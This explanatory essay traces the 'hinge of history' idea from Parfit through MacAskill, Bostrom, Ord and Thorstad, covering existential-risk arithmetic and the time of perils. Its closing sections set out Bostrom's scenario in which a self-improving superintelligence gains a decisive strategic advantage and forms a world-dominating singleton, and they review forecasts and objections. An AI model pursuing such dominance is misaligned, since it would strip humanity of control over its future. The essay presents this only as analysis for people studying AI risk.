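# Nick Bostrom and the "hinge of history": how the belief that our time decides the future reached Silicon Valley

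## What is the "hinge of history", and whose idea is it?

The hinge of history is the claim that people alive now, or in the next few centuries, have more influence over humanity's future than anyone before or after them. The British philosopher Derek Parfit named the claim in 2011. Since 2019 philosophers have debated whether it is true, many of them in or near effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. The answer affects how people use their money and careers. Those who believe the claim have a reason to act at once, while those who doubt it may do better to save their money for richer and wiser successors to spend.

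The phrase is Parfit's, but much of the argument behind it comes from Nick Bostrom, a Swedish-born philosopher who has spent his career studying how humanity might destroy itself and what would happen if machines became smarter than people.

### Parfit's three statements

Parfit (1942–2017) worked on personal identity, rationality and ethics at All Souls College, Oxford. In *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020), a chapter for a volume on Parfit's legacy, the philosopher William MacAskill lists three occasions when Parfit made the claim.

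Parfit's earliest statement of the idea is in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the book that turned population ethics, the study of how to value lives that may or may not come to exist, into a serious field. Parfit wrote that the part of moral theory dealing with future generations is the most important part, because "the next few centuries will be the most important in human history". He doesn't go on to argue for that premise. The sentence is easy to miss. MacAskill, who borrowed Parfit's later phrase "hinge of history" for a forum post in 2019, learned of it only when a reader pointed it out.

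Parfit introduced the phrase itself twenty-seven years later, in the final pages of the second volume of *On What Matters* (2011): "We live during the hinge of history." He argued that two centuries of scientific and technological discovery had made the world change faster than ever, and that people would soon have even greater powers to transform their surroundings, themselves and their successors. If they acted wisely for a few centuries, humanity would survive "its most dangerous and decisive period", and its descendants could spread through the galaxy. His conclusion, which MacAskill also quotes, was "What now matters most is that we avoid ending human history." The idea of people remaking themselves was by then familiar from transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to exceed the present limits of human bodies and minds. Bostrom had been defending that view in his writing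 for a decade.

Parfit made the strongest version of the claim in a 2015 talk at the Oxford Union. MacAskill dates the talk to June, while *Hinge of history*, a reference entry on effective altruism's main discussion site, the EA Forum, dates it to October 10. Parfit said it now seemed fairly likely that there are no other intelligent beings in the observable universe. If so, only humans could found a galaxy-wide civilisation, which might last for billions of years and give its members much better lives than most people have had. But "we could blow it, we could end it." The present might therefore be the critical period in the history of the whole universe, not just of our species.

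That reasoning shows how much is at stake but not why the stakes should peak now, since a plague that wiped out the human race ten thousand years ago would have prevented the same galactic future. Parfit had a separate argument for the timing, the only one that MacAskill found. Various things could end human history soon, the simplest being a very large asteroid, and settling other parts of space would protect people against many of them. Once people have spread out, the danger passes. This argument picks out a very long period, because humans have always lived on a single planet. To narrow it to "the next few centuries", Parfit also needed his point from 2011 that technology has recently changed both the dangers and what people can do about them.

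### Sagan's time of perils

The astronomer Carl Sagan had told a similar story in *Pale Blue Dot* (1994), which he imagined might happen on many planets. Life forms, intelligence evolves, and the intelligent creatures discover that nature obeys laws they can use to save or take lives on an unprecedented scale. Some civilisations set limits on what anyone may do and "safely pass through the time of perils". Others are less lucky or less careful, and die out.

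MacAskill believes that Sagan influenced Parfit. If he did so through this book, it can only have affected Parfit's later statements, because the sentence from 1984 predates it by ten years. The two also differ over what would be lost if humanity failed. Sagan describes many worlds, some of which survive, while Parfit suspected that ours was the only one, which is why he mentioned the universe.

### Three things a hinge could be

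"Most important" can mean several things, and Parfit's 2011 passage combines at least three of them. A hinge might be the most dangerous time, when humanity is most likely to bring about its own end. It might be the most eventful time, when the world changes fastest and the things that shape the future happen. Or it might be the time when a given amount of money or work does the most to improve the future. Parfit touched on all three when he wrote that this period is the most dangerous one, that the world has never changed so fast, and that wise action now will carry humanity through.

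MacAskill illustrates the difference with a hunter-gatherer who once had the chance to shape the entire future of the human race, but did not know it and could not have found out. MacAskill calls such a moment "pivotal" because it affected everything that came later. Yet it offered no useful opportunity, since nobody could have told the hunter-gatherer what to do. Even if a donor could have sent money back in time, it would have been wasted without an explanation. If humanity's survival had been at stake, the moment would also have been as dangerous as any in history, but effort spent on it would still have been no more likely to do good.

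On MacAskill's definition, a person can also have enormous influence without changing anything. An example would be somebody in 1910 who knew what Hitler would go on to do and could have talked him out of politics, but did not try.

MacAskill wants to measure the third idea, effort doing the most good. He calls it influentialness and defines it as the expected good that one unit of resources does if someone spends it directly at a given time. The economist Philip Trammell had called it "hingeyness", which MacAskill thought sounded too unserious. The adjective "hingey" had reached general readers by the time of History News Network's *Are We Living at the "Hinge of History"?* (2020). In Trammell's model, the good a donor does at any time depends on how much the donor spends, how quickly the returns to extra spending fall off, and a scale factor for the opportunities available then. Influentialness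 is the scale factor, so if it doubles and the rest stays fixed, the same gift does twice the good.

Strictly, the measure applies to a particular person at a particular time. A poor farmer in the Central African Republic has no access to whatever opportunities exist to safeguard the distant future, so how influential the age is makes no difference for that farmer.

This meaning is more useful than the more dramatic ones because it helps people decide whether to act now or wait, and waiting can look very attractive. MacAskill points out that money invested at a real return of 5 per cent grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years. That figure overstates the case for waiting, because the world economy would grow too. But if the fund's returns beat economic growth by one percentage point a year, its share of the world economy would still grow sevenfold. A donor who spends today is betting that today's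 opportunities are good enough to make up for the lost growth. High danger and rapid change may be reasons to think they are, but neither is enough to prove it.

MacAskill admits that his definition may produce a claim quite far from anything Parfit would have endorsed. Parfit spoke of the next few centuries. MacAskill asks whether people living today are "among the very most influential people ever", out of an astronomical number still to come, because if the most influential time is even a hundred years away, it makes sense to save resources for it. Parfit could therefore be right about the next few centuries even if MacAskill is right to doubt the claim about today. MacAskill also reads Parfit as claiming only that *if* civilisation survives the next few centuries, people now are among the most influential who will ever live. In *The Hinge of History Hypothesis*, a reply to MacAskill,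 Andreas Mogensen complains that even the tightened definition leaves important ambiguities.

### Two routes to the claim

MacAskill identifies two worldviews that might lead someone to believe we live at the hinge of history. Both presuppose longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Both also assume that everyone's good counts equally, whenever they live, and that nearly all value lies in the far future. Someone who cares mainly about the next two generations can agree that the times are dangerous without believing that we live at the hinge of history.

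One picture is Sagan's time of perils. With nuclear weapons people acquired the means to destroy themselves, and with advances in synthetic biology they may soon be able to make new pathogens that could kill everyone. On this view, within a few centuries either people become wise enough to manage their technology or they spread to other planets, and the risk falls. Bostrom calls this kind of danger existential risk. Bostrom (2009) defined an existential disaster as one that would either extinguish the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The term therefore covers a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow, as well as extinction. The picture depends on the danger being temporary. If the risk of extinction stayed at one in ten per century forever, humanity could expect to last only about ten more centuries, and surviving this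 one would leave it facing the same risk in the next. Today's precautions could not then secure a vast future. The danger must also be one that people can do something about, because otherwise, as MacAskill says, it is of interest only to historians.

The other picture is value lock-in, in which a new technology lets whoever controls it fix their values in place for the rest of the future. This could happen without anyone dying, and a large population might then live for billions of years under the preferences of whoever was in charge at one moment. MacAskill links the view above all to Bostrom and to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, who both see superintelligence as the decisive technology. Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human minds in practically every field, including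 scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. This excludes the chess computer Deep Blue, which is good at only one thing, as well as corporations and the scientific community, which aren't unified enough to count as an intellect. If a superintelligence could improve itself until no one could resist it, its goals, or those of the people who managed to control it, would determine what happened to everything within reach.

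Lock-in is a much bolder idea than the time of perils, because it places nearly all of history's importance in a few decades rather than spreading it over centuries. People often believe both. Toby Ord, who wrote a doctorate under Parfit, defended the time of perils at length in *The Precipice* (2020). He put the existential risk this century at about one in six and attributed almost two-thirds of it to superintelligence with the wrong goals.

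### Bostrom's part

Bostrom studied physics, philosophy and computational neuroscience before earning a doctorate at the London School of Economics in 2000. According to his *Curriculum Vitae*, he directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford from its founding in 2005 until it closed in 2024, and he now runs a small nonprofit, the Macrostrategy Research Initiative. His best-known book, *Superintelligence* (2014), was a New York Times bestseller.

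Bostrom does not seem to use Parfit's phrase. It does not appear in his website's notes on his main papers on risk and AI, or in Max Raskin's long *Interview with Nick Bostrom*, though he has some 200 publications and a stray use would be easy to miss. People who know the work well disagree about whether he holds the view. Mogensen lists him with Sagan, Parfit and Ord among those who do. In the EA Forum entry, Parfit, Ord and the essayist Holden Karnofsky appear as explicit supporters, while the hypothesis is only "arguably implicit" in Bostrom and Yudkowsky. MacAskill goes further, saying both men are quite aware of claiming that the invention of superhuman AI will be the most important event in history.

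MacAskill is clearly right on that last point. In 2003 Bostrom wrote that superintelligence would be "the most important invention ever made". In the preface to *Superintelligence*, he described the challenge posed by superintelligence as "quite possibly the most important and most daunting" that humanity has faced, and probably the last. In an interview about the book, published as *Letter from Utopia*, he said it would be "arguably the most important event in all of human history" if AI researchers achieved their original goal.

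But these claims are about an event, whenever it comes, and they place the hinge of history in our time only if that event is close. Bostrom was careful on this point in 2014. He gave human-level machine intelligence "a fairly sizeable chance" of arriving by mid-century and allowed that it might come much later. A reader could accept that and still place the hinge in the 2200s, so the forum's "arguably implicit" was a fair description of the book. That description fits his views less well now, since he writes on his website that "the world is quickening" and that the birth of superintelligence is "presumably not very far off".

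## Why does Bostrom think so much depends on the present?

In four papers between 2002 and 2013, Bostrom argued that humanity could have an enormous future, that new technologies might soon destroy that future, and that the danger may well fall if people get through the next few centuries. He wrote mostly about the size of the future and the ways to lose it. He gave only a few paragraphs to the idea that the danger may fall, though without it there is much less reason to think the present matters more than other times.

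### What counts as an existential risk

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) introduced the term "existential risk" by sorting risks according to how many people they affect and how badly. A car theft affects one person, who can recover. Genocide destroys a whole people, while the thinning of the ozone layer affects everyone but leaves room to recover. An existential risk threatens all of humanity with something it can't recover from. A Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years would not qualify, and Bostrom called even the worst wars and plagues of the past "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". He wrote that they were tragic for those who lived through them but did not settle the long-term fate of the species.

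In 2002 Bostrom divided existential disasters into bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) used plainer names and defined the categories in terms of "technological maturity", the point at which a civilisation has nearly the greatest economic productivity and control over nature it could ever achieve.

| Class | What happens | Example |
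|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Intelligent life from Earth dies out before reaching technological maturity | An engineered virus kills everyone |
| Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches maturity | A stable world regime blocks new technology for good |
| Flawed realisation | Humanity reaches maturity in a way that wastes most of its potential and that nobody can put right | Machines without consciousness replace people |
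| Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and later loses them | A hostile alien civilisation attacks |

Bostrom includes permanent stagnation on the list because he values what mature technology would make possible. He would count it as an existential catastrophe if humanity lived peacefully and happily on Earth for a billion years but never advanced far beyond today's technology. He suggests that permanently losing the chance to transform human biology might also be one. Readers who don't share his transhumanism can reject this and still accept his argument about extinction.

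### How much there is to lose

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He believed most people see the greatest difference between peace and the war that leaves survivors. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because civilisation is only a few thousand years old and the Earth should stay habitable for at least another billion years.

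Bostrom quotes this passage and estimates how much future life there could be. If a billion people can live on Earth at any one time, for a billion years, and each lives for about a century, there could be 10¹⁶ future lives, or ten million billion. Expanding into space would allow many more. He gives a lower bound of 10³⁴ years of biological human life in the part of the universe people could reach, and 10⁵⁴ years of experience if most future minds run on computers powered by stars. He acknowledges that some of the inputs are debatable, but the totals are so large that an error of a factor of a thousand in one of them would not affect the conclusion.

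His best-known example uses only the smallest figure, 10¹⁶ lives. Reducing existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point changes the probability by 10⁻⁸, so it saves 10⁸ lives, or a hundred million, in expectation, meaning on average across all the ways things might turn out. The reduction would almost certainly make no difference, but in the rare case where it did, it would save all 10¹⁶ lives.

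Bostrom repeats the calculation for minds run on computers. The estimate here is 10⁵⁴ years of life, or 10⁵² ordinary lives. Even if that estimate has only a one per cent chance of being right, he says, reducing existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would be worth 10²⁰ lives. His figures actually give 10³⁰, so he understated his own case by a factor of ten billion.

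These sums assume, as Bostrom states, that lives usually have positive value, that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and that it doesn't matter when a life takes place or whether the person exists yet. Counting people who may never exist affects the result by far more than the other assumptions. Without them, a cut of 10⁻⁸ in the risk of extinction is worth about 60 lives, because about six billion people were alive when Bostrom first wrote on the subject.

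He had considered this objection ten years earlier. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) considers a "person-affecting" view, which holds that we owe nothing to people whose existence depends on what we do. Extinction would then be bad mainly because it would cut about 40 years from each current life. He accepts that preventing it would be very important, in the same range as tackling poverty, hunger and disease, but would not override everything else. He then tries to restore the larger stakes by supposing that some people alive today might live long enough to enjoy the wealth of a space-faring civilisation. Even a one per cent chance of billions of years of life could be worth a great deal to them. This gives people alive today a reason to want technology quickly, before they die of old age, and that speed conflicts with safety.

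The 2013 paper also gives reasons that don't involve adding up possible lives. The philosopher Robert Adams saw the future of humanity as a shared project to which people owe some loyalty, and Bostrom adds that each generation may have a duty to pass on what it inherited. These are good reasons not to let humanity die out, but they don't produce a figure like a hundred million lives or establish how much else people should give up to reduce the risk slightly.

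### Safety before speed

*Astronomical Waste* begins by arguing that each year of delay in settling space wastes energy from stars that could support people. Bostrom estimates that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10¹³ stars. Each could power 10⁴² computer operations a second, and a human brain needs about 10¹⁷, so the supercluster could support 10³⁸ minds at a time. A century's delay therefore loses roughly 10³⁸ potential lives, or about 10²⁹ every second. Even if there were only biological humans, the loss would be more than ten trillion potential lives a second.

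Bostrom concludes from this that a utilitarian who wants as much total well-being as possible should put safety ahead of fast technological development, making it "priority number one, two, three and four". Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades would lose only a tiny fraction of what they offer, while extinction would lose all of it. He calculates that, for such a utilitarian, reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years. If the resources will last for at least a billion years, 10 million years is at most one per cent of that time.

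The trade-off again depends on counting possible people, since everyone alive today would be dead long before the 10 million years were over. It also assumes that waiting is safe, but a civilisation that delays a dangerous technology for a century remains exposed to every other danger in the meantime. This matters when people apply the argument to AI.

The title of Bostrom's paper makes its conclusion easy to miss. According to the EA Forum's entry *Astronomical waste*, people usually use the phrase to mean the loss from extinction, but Bostrom meant the loss from delay.

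Bostrom first turned the priority on safety into a rule in 2002. He called it "maxipok": maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. Under the better-known maximin rule, by contrast, people choose the action with the best worst case. Since some cosmic accident could always kill everyone, the worst case is extinction whatever anyone does, and maximin implies that we should, in his words, "all start partying as if there were no tomorrow". He offers maxipok only as a rule of thumb for people acting out of concern for humanity as a whole, and accepts that there are other moral aims.

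Under maxipok, all outcomes without a catastrophe count as equally good. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) illustrates the problem with a choice about world government. Suppose a strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction from bioterrorism from one per cent to zero, but its more authoritarian control would make the future five per cent less valuable for ever. Someone following maxipok would choose the world government, even though the 99 per cent chance of a full-value future without it is worth more than the certainty of a future with 95 per cent of that value.

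Maxipok works only if nearly all possible futures are either very good or almost worthless, so that the chance of catastrophe is the only thing worth changing. Bostrom has said that the concept of existential risk is most useful in such a case, and has suggested that any sufficiently good civilisation might gradually approach the best possible one. But an immortal dictator could avoid extinction, learn what is morally best and not care. I think this example shows that maxipok can mislead even people who accept all of Bostrom's assumptions about value. It doesn't make the present less important, because *Beyond Existential Risk* also warns that decisions about power, values and institutions might become permanent during the coming century.

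### Why the danger has to pass

Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁶ lives assumes that people who survive the present danger will go on to fill the whole billion years. The philosopher David Thorstad tested what happens without that assumption. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, starts from a simple model by Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Each century of human life is worth the same amount, *v*. Each carries the same risk of catastrophe, *r*, and every catastrophe means extinction. Humanity has a chance of 1 − *r* of surviving this century, (1 − *r*)² of surviving the next one too, and so on. Adding up all the centuries gives the expected value of the future:

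*v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

The future is worth only 4*v* if the risk is 20 per cent per century, but 999*v* if the risk is 0.1 per cent.

Suppose somebody halves this century's risk from 20 to 10 per cent and leaves later risks alone. Surviving this century is worth 5*v*, made up of the century itself and the 4*v* that can be expected afterwards. The chance of surviving rises from 80 to 90 per cent, so the gain is 0.5*v*, or half a century of human life. Removing a fraction *f* of this century's risk gains *fv*, whatever the risk per century was to begin with, so even removing all of it would gain only *v*. When the risk is higher, people have more danger to remove but a shorter expected future to save, and the two effects cancel out.

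Reducing the risk is worth far more if the danger is temporary. Suppose the risk is 20 per cent this century and 0.1 per cent in every later one. Surviving this century is then worth 1,000*v*, and halving this century's risk gains 100*v*, which is 200 times as much as before.

Bostrom's own example can go through the same model. A billion people who each live for a century make *v* equal to a billion lives. The value of cutting this century's risk by a millionth of a percentage point then depends on what happens to the risk afterwards:

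| Risk in each later century | Expected lives gained |
|---|---|
| 20% | 50 |
| 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 0.01% | 100,000 |
| None for a billion years | 100,000,000 |

So the risk has to fall to something like one in ten million per century to get close to Bostrom's hundred million. Ord estimates the risk from natural hazards alone at one in ten thousand for the next century. If that risk stayed the same for ever, the gain would be a thousandth of what Bostrom calculated, even after people had eliminated every danger of their own making.

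Thorstad tries several ways to rescue the case without assuming that the danger passes. Later centuries might be worth more than this one, because more people will live in them and live better. If their value grows in proportion to time, removing a tenth of this century's 20 per cent risk gains 0.5*v* instead of 0.1*v*, and if it grows with the square of time, 4.5*v*. Someone might also find a way to reduce the risk in every future century, but cutting it by a tenth would gain only five-ninths of *v*. Assuming that the danger does pass helps much only if it passes soon. If the risk later falls to 0.1 per cent, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 16*v* when the dangerous period lasts two centuries, but 2.8*v* when it lasts ten and 0.4*v* when it lasts twenty.

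In 2013 Bostrom wrote that working out the value of reducing risk requires an estimate of the chance of ruin after technological maturity, which he thought might be extremely low. He left that chance out of the calculation that people quote.

Bostrom also doesn't need to be sure that the danger will pass. If there is one chance in a hundred that it will vanish almost completely, his tiny reduction in risk is still worth about a million lives. Thorstad concludes that the time of perils hypothesis is probably false, but to defeat an argument from expected value he would need to show that it is extremely improbable. He could instead deny that small chances of vast rewards should guide decisions. Bostrom acknowledges in a footnote that such chances raise unresolved problems. Thorstad mentions the same worry in a later version of his paper, *High risk, low reward*, but doesn't rely on it, because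 he wants to persuade people who accept standard expected utility theory and give possible people full moral weight.

### How dangerous is this century?

If the danger is temporary, its present size matters a great deal. Bostrom expects little of it to come from nature, since humans have survived asteroids, volcanoes and disease for hundreds of thousands of years. They have no such record with new technologies. He traces the first man-made existential risk to the atomic bomb test of 1945, because some of the scientists had worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. People now know that this was physically impossible, but a danger that nobody can yet rule out is still a risk to those deciding whether to take it.

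In 2002 Bostrom thought it would be misguided to put the total probability of existential disaster below 25 per cent. He set no time limit, so the figure can't be compared with estimates for a single century. When he ranked the ways humanity might suddenly die out, he put the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first, meaning tiny self-replicating robots that could eat the biosphere. Badly programmed superintelligence came fourth, after nuclear war and the possibility that we live in a computer simulation and somebody turns it off. Nobody has built the robots, and Bostrom said he meant the ranking mainly as a basis for discussion.

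In 2013 he described estimates of 10 to 20 per cent for this century as fairly typical among people who had studied the question. One source was an informal poll of experts, mostly academics, whose median estimate for human extinction by 2100 was 19 per cent. Ord's later figure of one in six is in the same range. These figures are judgements rather than measurements, and Bostrom (2009) concedes in *The Future of Humanity* that scholars who fear for humanity's survival may be more likely to write books about it.

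A forecasting tournament in 2022 produced much lower estimates. Ezra Karger, Philip Tetlock and their colleagues recruited specialists in the various dangers and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting events over shorter periods. The median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at about one per cent, and the median specialist at about six per cent. Months of argument did little to narrow the gap. Ord's figure also covers disasters that leave people alive, such as a permanent tyranny, which explains some of the difference between him and the forecasters. But it can't explain the disagreement between specialists and superforecasters, since both groups answered the same question. Nobody has shown that skill at predicting the next year or two carries over to the rest of the century.

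In Thorstad's model, if the risk is the same in every century, the lower forecast doesn't change the gain from halving this century's risk. But if the risk is one per cent now and 0.1 per cent in later centuries, halving this century's risk gains 5*v*, compared with 100*v* if the current risk is 20 per cent. On the superforecasters' estimate, this century would then still be more dangerous than later ones, but making it safer would gain about a twentieth as much.

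### What could end the danger?

Bostrom comes closest to the hinge of history idea in *The Future of Humanity*. "One might argue", he writes, that this century or the next few will be "a critical phase for humanity", after which civilisation could expect to last for an extremely long time. He thinks that human life as we know it occupies a narrow band of possible technological development, and that civilisation will probably leave that band eventually, either by dying out or by becoming much more capable. In 2013 he compared humanity to a rocket in midair, which would be safe on the launch pad or in space but can't stay where it is. The comparison supports the idea that our present condition is temporary, though it could still last for thousands of years.

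One reason to expect safety afterwards is that people may run out of dangerous things to invent. Bostrom conjectures that if research continues, humanity will eventually acquire every important capability that technology can provide. If the great technological revolutions all happen within several hundred years and none destroys humanity, few new dangers will remain. But old inventions don't go away, and a weapon that everyone knows how to make could be used at any time.

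Bostrom illustrated this problem in 2013 by comparing invention to drawing balls from an urn. A black ball would be a discovery that is easy to use, does enormous harm and allows no effective defence. Nuclear weapons might have been one if they had not required rare and expensive material. In 2019 he developed the image into the "vulnerable world hypothesis", which holds that at some level of technology the devastation of civilisation becomes almost certain unless the world changes how it governs itself. At present, no authority can reliably stop states from doing terrible things, and states cannot reliably stop small groups from doing them either. He considered much stronger global governance and near-universal surveillance as possible remedies. If the hypothesis is true, the danger will not pass on its own, and somebody would have to build institutions to end it. Bostrom had already warned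 in 2013 that institutions with such powers could become a permanent tyranny.

Protective technology might make such drastic measures less necessary. In 2002 Bostrom recommended "differential technological development", or developing defences such as vaccines faster and the weapons they protect against more slowly. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked at OpenAI, gave a reason in 2020 to think that societies will do this as they grow richer. In his economic model, some workers produce goods to consume, which raises the risk, and others produce safety, which lowers it. As people get richer, extra consumption means less to them and they have more to lose, so a rational society moves workers and research into safety. Under a range of assumptions, the risk rises at first and then falls towards zero.

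Thorstad considers this probably the best argument for a time of perils, but he doubts that it works. The dangers that worry people most come from new technology, not from consumption, and safety research can itself be dangerous. A system for deflecting asteroids away from the Earth could also send one towards it. The model also assumes that societies spend the right amount on safety, which Bostrom gives good reasons to doubt. Every country benefits when another pays to prevent extinction, so each has an incentive to spend too little, and future people, who would benefit most, can't contribute.

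Sagan and Ord put more hope in wisdom. Ord compares humanity to a young person who has grown powerful before learning prudence and patience, and who may still grow up. Thorstad asks how growing up would reduce the risk by a factor of hundreds or thousands. He argues that if a country with five per cent of the world's people started to care about everyone, the number of people it cared about would grow only twentyfold. This seems to overlook that countries that trusted one another could also stop racing to build weapons, which might remove a danger altogether. Thorstad is more convincing when he asks for evidence that humanity will become wiser, since neither Sagan nor Ord explains in much detail how that would happen.

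Parfit expected the danger to pass because he thought people would settle space, and Elon Musk has given protection from it as a reason for going to Mars. Settling space would help most against natural dangers. But Ord estimates the total risk this century at more than a thousand times the natural risk, and settlers would take many of the other dangers with them. Ord doubts that settling space would be enough, because a hostile AI or a bad ideology could spread from planet to planet.

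Rendall (2024) replies in *Space settlement and the time of perils* that only some of the settlements would have to survive. People might move to distant planets to get away from everyone else, and refuse all contact. The distance would make them hard to attack and give enemies little reason to try. A commenter called titotal objected that an AI able to kill everyone on Earth could probably also reach a colony on Pluto, where people would depend on fragile life support. Settlements around other stars would be safer, but they are much further off. At a risk of 20 per cent per century, humanity has only about an 11 per cent chance of surviving the next ten centuries, so a refuge that takes a thousand years to build would probably come too late.

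Bostrom's other reason is superintelligence. In 2009 he suggested that a civilisation that survived the creation of superintelligence could rely on "superintelligent foresight and planning", and in 2013 he added that it might also be able to solve its problems of global coordination. Superintelligence could thus provide the wisdom, defences and institutions that people seem unlikely to develop quickly by themselves. Thorstad leaves this possibility out of his assessment, explaining in a footnote that it raises too many difficult questions for one paper. Rendall thinks the omission puts "a big asterisk" on Thorstad's argument.

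## Why would superintelligence settle the future?

Bostrom's papers on existential risk treated the present mainly as a dangerous period that people need to survive. His book *Superintelligence* gave a reason to think that something people build in this period could also choose what comes after it. Its argument has five steps:

1. Engineers build a machine that matches people in general intelligence.
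2. The machine takes over the work of improving itself, and progress speeds up greatly.
3. The first project to pull ahead gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let it dominate the world.
4. It uses that lead to form a "singleton", a single power at the top with no serious rival.
5. The singleton spends the resources of the reachable universe on its own goals, whatever they are.

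Bostrom presented this as a serious possibility, not a certainty. In *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, Betz (2017) maps the book's argument thesis by thesis, and its central conclusion is only that catastrophe is a plausible default outcome of an intelligence explosion. The hinge claim doesn't depend on catastrophe, because a singleton with good goals would settle the future just as firmly.

### From human level to superintelligence

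The second step goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual activity. A machine that beat people at every such activity could therefore design even better machines, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". Leopold Aschenbrenner quotes the passage in *II. From AGI to Superintelligence* (2024). He thinks hundreds of millions of AIs doing AI research could fit a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less.

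Bostrom expressed the idea as a formula. Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review of the book, describes it in words that amount to this:

rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the skilled effort that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At first the effort comes from human engineers. After what Bostrom calls the crossover, most of it comes from the system itself, so each improvement increases the effort that goes into the next one.

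That doesn't guarantee an intelligence explosion. Suppose the machine does all the work of improving itself, and its effort rises in proportion to its intelligence. If improvement never gets harder, intelligence grows exponentially. If every doubling of intelligence makes further improvement twice as hard, the two effects cancel out and intelligence grows at a steady pace. If the difficulty rises faster than that, progress slows even as the machine gets smarter.

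Bostrom expected that making a machine more intelligent would be fairly easy around the human level. Following Yudkowsky, he suggested that the gap between a village idiot and Einstein is probably smaller than the gap between Einstein and a superintelligence, so a machine might pass through the human range quickly. He did not rule out a slow takeoff lasting decades, but he thought a faster one more likely.

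Critics replied that Bostrom hadn't shown how the difficulty of improving AI would change. Katja Grace, a researcher who ran an online reading group on the book, found surprisingly little evidence that technologies advance much faster when people spend more on them. A reader in one of the group's discussions, *Superintelligence 6* (2014), pointed out that the effort put into many kinds of projects grows all the time without leading to explosive progress. Bostrom had given no figures to show why AI should be different.

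Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern AI, suspected that AI research might hit a limit because problems become exponentially more complex. The same limit might explain why whales and elephants, which have bigger brains than people, aren't superintelligent. Bengio imagined computers that were as smart as people but had faster access to knowledge. AI has since proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, so any such limit isn't at the human level in every field. Bengio now warns of existential risk from AI. But the reader's complaint about the missing figures still holds, because nobody knows how quickly problems get harder beyond the level of the best human researchers.

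### How much AI research does AI do?

AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies and does a growing share of their research. The feedback that Good described has therefore begun, but research that is only partly automated can still be slow. If AI did half of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only twice as fast, and if it did 90 per cent instantly, ten times as fast. Some of the remaining time would be spent waiting for experiments, and adding researchers would not shorten an experiment that needs thousands of chips for a month.

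The programmer Maciej Cegłowski identified a similar condition in his 2016 talk *Superintelligence* (Idle Words). He said Bostrom's argument depends on a machine being able to redesign itself and switch to the new design without having to relearn everything on a human timescale. AI companies still put each new generation of models through a long training run.

Forecasters disagree about how long the rest will take. In *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, Douthat (2025) interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher who helped write the scenario *AI 2027*. In the scenario, AI can do the work of software engineers by early 2027 and then takes over AI research as a whole. Kokotajlo thought it might take a year or less to get from systems similar to those of 2025 to systems better than the best people at everything. By the interview, in May 2025, he had moved his best guess from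 2027 to 2028.

Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have said superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he wrote that he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was AI's rapid progress in mathematics. But mathematics may be an unusually favourable case, because a computer can check a proof quickly, while testing a new way of training AI requires expensive experiments.

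The researcher Ege Erdil was more cautious in a debate that Patel published later that month, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median estimate for full automation was 2040. Both men's dates fall well within Parfit's "next few centuries".

### Could one project dominate the world?

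Grace (2014) summarises Bostrom's reasoning about the third step in *Superintelligence 7*. In the historical cases he examined, the leading project was a few months to a few years ahead of the next one. How much a lead matters depends on the speed of progress. A rival six months behind has 84 per cent of the leader's ability if ability doubles every two years, but less than 2 per cent if it doubles every month.

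Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, objected in the same discussion that new technologies usually spread. Their inventors sell them, because a technology is more useful when more people have it, and a small group that keeps one to itself still does research more slowly than the rest of the world. Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete everyone else. Another reader replied that the team could steal what others produced, or take on only the strongest armies. Christiano thought it more likely that somebody would seize the assets of such a dominant company. But he agreed that a very fast jump in ability could give one project a decisive lead, especially if it surprised the world.

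AI companies have since become much larger. A company that spends $100 billion a year would need to become only 100 times as productive, but it would also find it much harder to surprise anyone.

The economist Robin Hanson doubted that any project could improve so much faster than the rest of the world. He saw intelligence as a collection of mental skills, so "there's no one place to improve it". Modern AI is evidence against this, because a better general-purpose model usually improves at many tasks at once. But his doubt about a single winner looks reasonable so far. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have models among the most capable, and the best downloadable Chinese models are only some months behind. Grace adds that an AI could be more capable than all of humanity and still not dominate the world, because different companies and governments might control different copies of it.

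A superintelligence would also need physical power. Douthat told Kokotajlo that even a brilliant design for a robot plumber would need land, factories and supply chains, and guessed that mass production would take five to ten years. Kokotajlo expected substantially faster progress, because governments afraid of falling behind China would create special economic zones and cut red tape. His forecast therefore depends on people deciding to help as well as on the AI's intelligence.

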